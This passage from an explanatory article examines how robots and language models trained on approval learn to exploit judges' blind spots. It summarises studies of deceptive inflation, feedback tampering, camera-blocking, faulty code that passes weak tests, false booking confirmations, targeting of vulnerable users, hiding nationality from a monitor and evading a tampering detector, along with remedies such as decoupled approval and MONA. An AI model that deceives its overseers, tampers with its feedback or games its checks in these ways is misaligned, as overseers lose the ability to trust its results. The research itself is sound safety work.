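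Most of the result depends on the supervisor accepting plans with hidden hazards more often (95%) than safe plans (80%). Training on acceptance makes the robot safer in the long run if the supervisor accepts safe plans more often than every kind of unsafe plan. If the supervisor accepted plans with hidden hazards as often as safe ones, the unsafe share would fall from 10% and level off at 2.2%. If the supervisor accepted them 75% of the time, they would gradually disappear. So a supervisor who misses most hidden hazards can still train a safer robot, provided that the hazards don't make a plan more attractive.

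The supervisor doesn't have to spot the hazard in advance, either. Suppose someone looks behind the kettle after some of the runs, and the program withdraws the approval if they find a towel. If these inspections catch a share $q$ of the hidden hazards, the acceptance rate for plans with hidden hazards falls to $0.95(1-q)$. This drops below 80% once $q$ passes about 16%, so catching roughly one hidden hazard in six would reverse the trend.

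### When the judge sees only part of what happens

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case in which a learner knows more about the situation than its judge. They assume that people compare pairs of runs, as the raters of the grasping hand did. They have language-model assistants in mind, but their mathematics applies equally to a robot watched through a camera.

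In their model, the judge sees only some observations $\vec o$ of a run $\vec s$. From these, the judge forms a belief $B$ about what really happened, and values the run by the return $G$ to expect under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s')$$

Standard training assumes that the judge saw everything. With enough comparisons, it learns the apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the real return $G$, up to an arbitrary constant. It then searches for the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when it should search for the one with the highest average real return, $J$.

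Suppose a pan set down safely is worth 1 and a pan that causes damage is worth −1. In full view of the camera, the arm succeeds 80% of the time, so placing the pan there is worth 0.6 on average, and the supervisor values it correctly. Behind the kettle, the arm succeeds only 60% of the time, which is worth 0.2. But the supervisor can't see the result and assumes 90% of placements there are fine, which makes them look worth 0.8. Training therefore teaches the arm to put the pan behind the kettle. It would teach the arm to keep the pan in view if the supervisor assumed a success rate below 80% for the hidden spot.

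Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the judge overestimates its return by more than that of the truly best policy, and its apparent return is also higher. In their example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees a clean log may rate a failed installation with hidden errors above one with visible errors.

The opposite problem arises when the supervisor is too sceptical. Suppose the spot behind the kettle is really the best place on the counter, with a 95% success rate and a value of 0.9, but the supervisor assumes that only half of the placements there go well, which gives them an apparent value of 0. The arm could move the kettle aside afterwards to show the supervisor the pan. The extra time and risk would reduce the real value by 0.2, to 0.7, but the apparent value would rise from 0 to 0.7, so training teaches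 the robot to move the kettle every time.

In overjustification, a policy reduces how much the judge underestimates its performance, but achieves less than the best policy would. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't really among the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two faults. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.) The argument is short. Let $\bar E^+$ be a policy's average overestimate and $\bar E^-$ its average underestimate. The gap between its apparent and real value is then:

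$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

Neither fault requires intent. Both are defined only by the judge's errors and the policy's scores, so a simple program with no model of the judge can have either one. Lang and colleagues justify the word "deceptive" with a definition from philosophy that covers systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

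The gap disappears if the supervisor knows exactly how the robot behaves and reasons perfectly about it. A supervisor who knew that 40% of the placements behind the kettle go wrong would value them at 0.2 without seeing any of them. Lang and colleagues consider such a supervisor unrealistic. Training makes this knowledge even harder to acquire, because the robot's habits keep changing while the supervisor is learning them.

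A more practical remedy is to give the training program information about what the judge could see. In four versions of the researchers' software examples, the ordinary method never chose the best policy. A method that accounted for the judge's limited view chose it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. This method must be given each judge's beliefs about what they can't see, which differ from person to person.

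Even with that knowledge, the feedback may not contain the answer. If a pan on a bare slab and a pan on a towel look identical from the camera, the supervisor's judgements can reveal only an average of the two values. More judgements from the same camera won't reveal the value of each.

### Tests on language models

The most direct tests of whether training makes bad results harder for people to spot used language models rather than robots, so they are only a comparison here. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the usual method of training a reward model and then fine-tuning the language model with it.

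In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers knew the correct answers. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

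| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong ones. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, it was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. It learned to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people made up. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't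 putting in less effort.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original study's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They have not rerun the other two. Unless someone reproduces those results with the bugs fixed, the original study is better evidence that a model trained on a faulty reward can mislead people than that standard training makes models misleading.

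The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had co-led an experiment on that incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using repeated rounds of KTO, the method for learning from single labelled answers. Other language models played the users.

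The test most like the pan example involved booking a trip. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the simulated users couldn't see. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, and over rounds of training it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The users all lacked the same information, as do supervisors who all watch the pan through the same camera.

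Williams and colleagues then had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter let through. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour when the chatbot acted as a therapist, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

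In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful advice. When only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while behaving well with everyone else. A robot could similarly learn to behave well in kitchens where the camera has a clear view and badly in kitchens where it doesn't. Average scores across many kitchens would then hide the problem.

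Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users how to react, and they acknowledge that this feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about the effects of training on exploitable feedback, but little about how common such feedback is.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

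OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. As with the pan's acceptance rate, the figures OpenAI was watching had improved. Because OpenAI made several changes in the same update, we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

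### Robots trained on learned judges

Many robots now learn from scores given by a trained model, often one that rates a video of each attempt. The model can miss what the people who labelled its training data missed, and it can add mistakes of its own. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how large those mistakes are.

Researchers tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model read the instruction, watched the video and scored the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers then compared each score with a human-checked label. The best model was RoboReward 8B, which they had trained themselves and which was off by 0.67 of a level on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, by 0.91. The worst model was off by 1.61. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may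 do better.

Accuracy also varied widely between collections of videos. RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 levels on videos of a two-armed robot, about twice its average error. An engineer using it in a new kitchen couldn't assume that its average error would apply there.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with different judges and counted its successes in 20 trials:

| Judge during training | Toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
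|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training on a learned judge can teach a robot real skills, and training on the more accurate judge taught it more. Training on human judgement still gave the best results on both tasks, although with 20 trials the gap between 80% and 90% is only two successes.

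Gemini Robotics-ER made some basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the gripper slipped off the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to a run that opened it. It also gave full marks when the arm held the monkey above the towel without putting it down, so a robot trained on that score would gain nothing by lowering the monkey. OpenAI's raters made a similar mistake in 2017, when they also misjudged the positions of the robot and the object.

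Mistaking failures for successes does the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. The starting policy put the monkey on the towel in about 5% of attempts. In 1,000 such attempts, a judge that recognised every success but wrongly passed 5% of failures would reward 50 successes and about 48 failures, so almost half of its rewards would teach the robot the wrong thing. If the policy already succeeded 90% of the time, the same judge would reward 900 successes and 5 failures.

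Training might average out those 48 failures if they were all different, but if most were the same hovering pose, the robot could learn it as a trick, as the pan robot learned to use the space behind the kettle. Lee and colleagues give individual examples of mistakes, so it is unclear whether their robot learned to repeat any of them. The poor results with Gemini Robotics-ER could also come from scores too noisy for the robot to learn much from.

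The way Lee and colleagues built their training data suggests that a judge like theirs might miss behaviour that only looks right. Most public robot videos show successes, so they made failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with a different instruction. A video of a pepper going into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction says to clean the pot. Without these made-up failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. They also used real failures from tests of other robots. But none of the failures came from a robot trained to score well with the judge, so the judge had little chance to learn to detect behaviour that falsely appears successful.

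The scoring scale also covers only how well the final state matches the instruction, so a robot trained on the score alone gets no higher score for keeping the pan away from a plastic bottle on the way.

Other kinds of judge have their own weaknesses. Wan and colleagues describe checks that need fewer resources and use signals from inside the robot's own policy, such as how familiar an action is. A familiar failure can therefore score highly. Some robots practise inside a world model, which generates video of what would happen, and a judge may be less reliable there. In one test described in the survey, a judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated and real video. The developers attributed the difference to flaws in the generated images.

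According to Wan and colleagues, how much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how the judge is used. If engineers use it to sort existing recordings or compare finished policies, a low average error may be good enough, because these weren't made to suit the judge. But a robot that trains on the judge's scores is in effect searching for whatever scores well. One rare kind of failure that the judge rates highly can then spoil the training, even if the judge is right about almost everything else.

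For language models, researchers have measured how far training can push a reward model's score before real quality starts to fall. Wan and colleagues found this question largely unstudied in robotics. Their survey covers work published up to early July 2026, and every accuracy figure it collected came from behaviour that nobody had optimised to fool the judge. Developers of reward models report that their own models are hard to exploit, but no shared test compares them, for instance by rescoring the same runs with judges the robot never trained on.

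The evidence therefore doesn't show how often this problem occurs in robots. The 2017 grasp is a single clear example, and Lee and colleagues report error rates but no test of exploitation. Developers may also miss exploitation when it happens, because a robot that has learned to satisfy its judge produces the same rising scores as one that has learned the task. Wan and colleagues describe a method in which the policy, the world model and the judge all train on one another over several rounds. Its developers intend this to improve all three, but if they drift in the same direction, their scores will still agree.

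## Can a robot learn to influence the approval it receives?

A robot that sets the hot pan behind the kettle exploits an existing blind spot. It could also create one by sliding the kettle in front of the camera. The supervisor would then misjudge placements that they would have judged correctly before.

Putting the pan out of sight exploits an error without changing the judge. Sliding the kettle across is feedback tampering, because it changes what the judge can see. Feedback tampering means changing the judgement the robot receives without improving the thing being judged.

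A robot could tamper with the sensor, the record of judgements or the supervisor. Its arm might knock the camera sideways or lean on the accept button. Software that can write to the file of stored judgements could change them. A supervisor might also become more lenient if the robot asks about every trivial movement. In Anthropic's test of a coding assistant, testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

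If scores happen to rise after the arm bumps the camera, training makes the bump more likely.

### Choosing what the supervisor would rate highest

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. At each step, such an agent estimates how highly its supervisor would rate each possible action if the supervisor considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. TAMER does something similar, but uses quick button presses instead of considered ratings.

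Christiano contrasted this with an agent that pursues a goal. A robot with the goal of an undamaged worktop might lock everyone out of the kitchen if it found that this worked. An approval-directed robot would lock the door only if it expected the supervisor to rate that action highly. Christiano also argued that mistakes in the set-up would do less harm. A supervisor who rates actions carelessly gets a careless robot, whereas a robot with a slightly wrong goal may work hard against the people who set it. The drawback is that an action must look good to both the robot and the supervisor, so the weaker of the two limits the robot's performance.

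The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot estimates that the spot behind the kettle is the best place for the pan unless a towel is there. It assigns a 1% chance to the towel being there and predicts that the supervisor would know if it was. If the supervisor gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, that spot has an expected rating of 0.99, and the robot puts the pan there. If the supervisor instead gives −200 to starting a fire, the expected rating drops to about −1, and the robot puts the pan elsewhere.

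Critics objected that a robot that searches through enough long plans will eventually find one whose description misleads or manipulates the supervisor who reads it. Christiano responded by proposing that the supervisor rate individual actions, which can be too small to contain a whole scheme. He accepted that a wide enough search will still find single actions that people misjudge, and wanted the supervisor to be more capable than whatever generates the options. In the pan example, the supervisor understands what a kitchen is for better than the robot does, but may know less about what is behind the kettle.

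Other critics doubted that anyone could specify what a person would say after thinking at length, since this seems about as hard as specifying what the person wants. Another worry is that a robot might predict ratings using an internal process that pursues its own goals. Christiano suggested choosing the steps of that process by approval as well, but one critic thought this would only move the supervisor's errors into those steps.

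A robot could also interfere with how its ratings are entered. If the supervisor types in a rating after each action, the robot could take control of the keyboard and give that action a very high rating itself. A robot that predicts this rating would choose to take control of the keyboard, and its prediction would then come true.

### Separating the judged action from the executed one

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the program receives exactly the score the supervisor gave. Kumar and colleagues drop that assumption in their corrupted-feedback setting. In state $s$, the robot carries out an action $a$ and also submits a query $k$, the action it wants the supervisor to judge. The supervisor's true feedback is $\delta(s,k)$. The robot's action changes the state to $s'$, and the program receives

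$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\, k,\, \delta(s,k)\big)$$

The corruption function $c$ describes any change to the score before the robot receives it. The function depends on the new state because the robot's action may have moved the camera or changed the supervisor's mood. A separate reward, which the robot never sees, measures how well it actually did the job.

No method can learn under every kind of corruption. If $c$ turned every score into a 7, the scores would carry no information. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, therefore study a simple case, in which the new state adds the same amount to any score, whatever the query was:

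$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Suppose the supervisor's scores reach the program through a motorised dial on the kitchen counter. The robot can work, by setting the pan on the slab, or tamper, by leaning on the dial. The supervisor gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but leaning on the dial raises the score it shows by 5.

In ordinary training, the supervisor judges the action the robot has just taken. Working earns 1 and tampering earns $0 + 5 = 5$, so the robot learns to tamper. Setting the discount factor to zero, as TAMER does, doesn't prevent this because the extra 5 arrives immediately.

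In decoupled approval, the program draws two actions from the policy, independently of each other. The arm carries out one and the supervisor judges the other. The program then uses the score to adjust only the probability of the judged action. There are four possible scores:

| Action carried out | Score if the query is "work" | Score if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 6 | 5 |

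Ordinary training produces only the 1 in the top left and the 5 in the bottom right. Decoupled training produces all four scores, and in each row work scores 1 more than tampering. If the policy tampers 40% of the time, the average score is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 6 = 3$ for queries about work and $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2$ for queries about tampering. Tampering with the dial raises both averages by 2.

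Uesato and colleagues prove the same result for policies with many adjustable numbers $\theta$. Their update is the one COACH uses, applied to the query: the program multiplies the score by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because the two draws are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

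The last factor equals $\sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi(k \mid s)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the program therefore makes the same update it would have made with an accurate dial.

In the dial example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number and works 60% of the time. The direction is then $+0.4$ for work and $-0.6$ for tampering. With an honest dial, the average update is $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, towards work. With the corrupted dial, ordinary training gives $0.24 + 0.4 \times 5 \times (-0.6) = -0.96$, towards tampering. Decoupled training gives $0.6 \times 3 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 2 \times (-0.6) = 0.24$, the same as with an honest dial. Individual updates can still point the wrong way, so the robot may need many judgements before the errors cancel.

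Independent draws are not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also tested a Q-learning version on a two-action problem like this one, with a corruption of 10. In 100 runs from random starting values, the simplest version settled on the right action only 15% of the time. A policy that favours tampering both executes and queries it more often, so tampering receives more of the inflated scores. The researchers corrected for this by giving larger updates to queries the policy seldom makes, which raised the share of successful runs to 98%. No run that trained on the executed action succeeded.

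They also generated 1,000 small random problems in which the corruption was larger than the true rewards. The policy-gradient version, which uses the update above, reached at least 80% of the approver's true return in all of them. The same method without decoupling reached that level in 35% of them.

### When tampering favours some answers

The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. They call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the scores for queries about that same action.

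Suppose leaning on the dial adds 5 only when the query is about tampering. Queries about work then always score 1, while queries about tampering score 5 if the arm is leaning on the dial at the time and 0 otherwise. If a policy tampers 40% of the time, queries about tampering average 2, so training favours tampering. If it tampers less than 20% of the time, they average less than 1, and training favours work. Decoupling therefore protects a robot that seldom tampers at first but can reinforce tampering in one that already does it often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee holds if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

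Sliding the kettle in front of the camera probably breaks the assumption too. It would raise the score of a careless placement by hiding its faults, but would not raise the score of a careful one, which would have scored well anyway.

### Apples and movable blocks

REALab, which Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, is a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks on the floor stores the current feedback score. A character that picks up or pushes a block changes its own score. Moving one block corrupts only the current score, while moving the other also corrupts every later score.

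In the main task, the character collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10 by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so it should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their policies for about 100 million steps, and counted an episode as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10:

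| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, looking far ahead | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
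| True reward that the character could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from learning from approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. Characters trained this way tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but did not go looking for one. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for a character that gained nothing from tampering and presumably bumped into blocks by accident.

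The figures are averages over two training runs per method. The two runs differed by less than 3 percentage points for every method except ordinary reward, so the effect of decoupling is probably not due to chance. But decoupling made little difference in a second task, where the approver had learned to disapprove of tampering. All the approval-trained characters tampered in only 1–3% of episodes in that task, with or without decoupling, while those trained with ordinary reward still tampered in 68%.

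The detector's failure resembles the problem with learned judges of robot videos. The detector caught every episode with tampering when it was tested on a character that had not trained against it. When the researchers used it as a penalty during training, the character eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It then tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

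A network that had already learned the task from the true reward provided the approval in place of a person. In the main task, the network did not account for tampering, which made the test harder because the method couldn't rely on the approver to recognise it. Otherwise, the network was an unusually good supervisor, because it had learned the value of each action and didn't suffer from fatigue. A person would have to score an action the robot did not take by imagining its result while watching the robot do something else.

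### Approval before the action

Uesato and colleagues compare their method, decoupled approval, with a simpler arrangement in which the robot describes an action and the supervisor scores it before the robot acts. Because the score is already recorded, the action can't corrupt it. The pan robot's accept button and the red dot in SEED both work this way. Uesato and colleagues call this arrangement impractical because someone has to be available at every step. With decoupled approval, the supervisor can answer queries at a different time.

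Recording the score first doesn't stop an earlier action from affecting later scores. Suppose the supervisor rates "carry the pan to the slab" at 0.6 and "first slide the kettle to the left" at 0.5, because it is harmless but a waste of time. The kettle then blocks the camera. With a clear view, the next step, putting the pan down, gets an average rating of 0.7, because the supervisor notices when the arm does it badly. With the view blocked, the average is 0.95. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 compares

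$$0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 1.23 \qquad\text{with}\qquad 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 1.355$$

and teaches the robot to move the kettle. The supervisor scored each action before it happened, and neither action corrupted its own score. With a discount factor of zero, the comparison is between 0.6 and 0.5, and the robot leaves the kettle alone.

The supervisor also scores a proposal rather than the action itself. If a language model writes the proposal, training can favour whichever wording gets it accepted. "Set the pan down in the sheltered spot by the wall" may score higher than "set the pan down behind the kettle, where the camera can't see it". Neither a zero discount factor nor an early score prevents this, because the persuasion and the approval happen in the same step.

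### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A robot trained with a discount factor of zero needs someone else to look ahead for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this division of labour into a general method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favours the action with the highest sum of two scores:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big)$$

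The immediate reward $r^I$ is the reward the task gives at that step. The approval $r^A$ is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. Lifting the pan brings no immediate reward, but a supervisor who understands why the robot is lifting it can still approve. Farquhar and colleagues add to TAMER the aim of preventing reward hacking that takes several steps, and a rule that approval must not depend on what the action turns out to achieve.

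They state the benefit as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A choice has a control incentive on some quantity if a chain of arrows leads from the choice, through that quantity, to a score that counts in training that choice. In ordinary training, action $a_i$ affects the state $s_i$, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

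All those rewards count, so the choice has a control incentive on every later state and reward. In MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count when training $a_i$, and the choice affects them only through $s_i$, so it has a control incentive on that state and those two scores but not on $s_{i+1}$ or anything after it. Sliding the kettle may still lead to better ratings later, but those ratings no longer count when training the choice to slide it.

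The robot can still gain by influencing the supervisor's current judgement, making the action at hand look better than it is. The theorem also does not guarantee that a robot will never set up a later trick. If the supervisor thought the counter looked tidier with the kettle on the left and rated the move at 0.7, MONA would teach the robot to put it there, where it blocks the camera. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for the trick, since harmful plans that happen to look good at every step should be rare.

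In 2020, Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind decoupled approval, questioned the value of short-sighted training. A network can learn to plan ahead as part of its own calculations, whatever discount factor is used to train it. MONA removes one source of scheming, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### Blocking a camera to score twice

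The test closest to the hot pan is Camera Dropbox, a 4 by 4 grid where a simulated robot is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the robot first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in.

Each box earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A robot that does the job as intended therefore earns slightly less than 1, while one that blocks the camera and scores twice earns 1.5 even if it takes all 50 steps.

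Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With accurate approval, the one-step version learned to push in a single box, while versions that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, despite receiving the same approval. They got a similar result with neural networks. In their released data, ordinary training led the robot to block the camera and score twice in 91.5% of cases and to do the job as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

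The researchers tested whether MONA worked only because the robot never discovered that it could block the camera. They started one set of runs from a policy that always blocked it. MONA training replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

The simulated supervisor was very well informed. The researchers worked out the best policy for pushing in exactly one box and used the value of following it as the approval. They then added random noise to imitate a supervisor with poorer foresight. As the noise increased, the one-step robot failed to finish the job more often, and training had to look further ahead to compensate. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a number of steps to look ahead at which the robot usually did the job and never blocked the camera. With no approval at all, the robot also needed to look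 further ahead, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

To pick that number, the researchers had to know what the trick was and how long it took. In a variant where the robot needed two or three boxes to block the camera, training could take more future steps into account before the trick appeared. An engineer who hasn't thought of the trick can't measure how many steps are safe. Random noise is also a milder error than a blind spot, which produces the same mistake every time.

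### When approval depends on results

The other two experiments used language models, so they are only a comparison here, but they test mechanisms for which there is little evidence from robots. In one, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Ordinary training led the first model to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not written.

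In the other experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers set up the task so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but their finances only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model signalled nationality through the tone of its rewrite, describing the same facts more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality flagged almost none of the rewrites. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

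Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. An untrained copy of the model finished each task, and the result served as approval for the summary. The training horizon was still one step, but the approval now depended on the later steps. The model again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to that tone.

Robots that practise inside a world model could have the same problem. If engineers approve of sliding the kettle because a simulated run ends with a well-rated placement, their approval partly reflects the benefit of blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that supervisors instead predict how useful an action will be without watching what follows. The safest option they list is stricter, with supervisors approving only of actions that would help them finish the job themselves.

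This advice is hard to reconcile with the case for looking behind the kettle afterwards, because an inspection makes approval depend on results, and a robot could then gain by influencing what the inspector finds. Liang and colleagues (2025), whose work Farquhar and colleagues discuss, favour judging in hindsight and show raters simulated outcomes to reduce flattery. MONA does not prevent flattery, which takes only a single step. The better approach for a robot may depend on whether its supervisor's worst errors come from failing to foresee results or from being misled by results that the robot has arranged.

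### The strategies nobody can foresee

A supervisor can only approve of plans that make sense to them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. AlphaGo could discover it through ordinary training because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A supervisor who scored each move in advance would probably have given it a low score.

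A kitchen robot with a heat sensor might detect that the back of the slab is cool and empty when the supervisor can't see that spot. Under MONA, the robot learns not to use the spot, no matter how often using it would have been the right choice.

A robot trained with MONA can still find better actions than its supervisor would have chosen, provided that the supervisor recognises their value at each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected return from handing over to an expert after the current action, the trained policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. If the supervisor had perfect foresight, the policy would be as good as any other. In 2025, the researchers saw MONA as a method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose failures they thought people could still detect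 and correct.

### Replacing the perfect supervisor

In both lines of work, the simulated supervisor could already do the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests weaker supervisors. It repackages the public code and replaces the exact approval with a learned judge made of two models. One model predicts the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it belongs to the camera trick. The difference between the two probabilities is used as the approval.

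In Heath's best run with a learned judge, the robot never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, since that run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million.

The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence, because a robot that can barely push one box into a hole has had little chance to discover a trick that needs two boxes. Longer runs with the same judge would show whether the trick comes back as the robot improves. Using a learned judge also loses part of MONA's appeal, because somebody must be able to recognise the camera trick to train the second model.

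### How large should an action be?

Neither MONA nor approval before execution addresses deception within a single step. The chatbot that learned to report a failed booking as a success did so in one reply. In the programming experiment, a model could still cheat in its second step by writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step no larger than a supervisor can evaluate accurately.

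For robots, that advice conflicts with the need to save the supervisor's time. SEED needs fewer judgements because people approve whole skills. Uesato and colleagues expect people to find large actions more natural to approve, but warn that a single large action may include tampering. If the supervisor approves "clear the counter and put the pan on the slab", the arm can slide the kettle in front of the camera and set the pan down behind it, all within one approved step. If the supervisor approved each movement separately, they could see the kettle's new position before the pan moved, but they would have to judge many more proposals.

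These experiments don't show where that balance lies, because programs supplied the approval in all of them and none used a physical robot. A real arm could also influence its score in ways that nobody had programmed into the simulation, such as casting a shadow over the pan or splashing the lens.

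## How can safety be checked apart from approval?

MONA and decoupled approval reduce a robot's incentive to influence its supervisor, but neither helps the supervisor see the towel behind the kettle. Designers need other evidence about harm for that, such as readings from a force sensor in the arm's wrist, a physical model of how quickly the arm can stop, or a program that checks every run against a written rule. They can use this evidence while the robot trains, while it moves, or afterwards to measure how well it did.

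### A cost with a limit

During training, designers can count harm separately from progress. At each step, the robot receives a reward $r$ for the task and a cost $c$ for harm, for instance 1 whenever the pan knocks something over. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep within a budget for each kind of harm:

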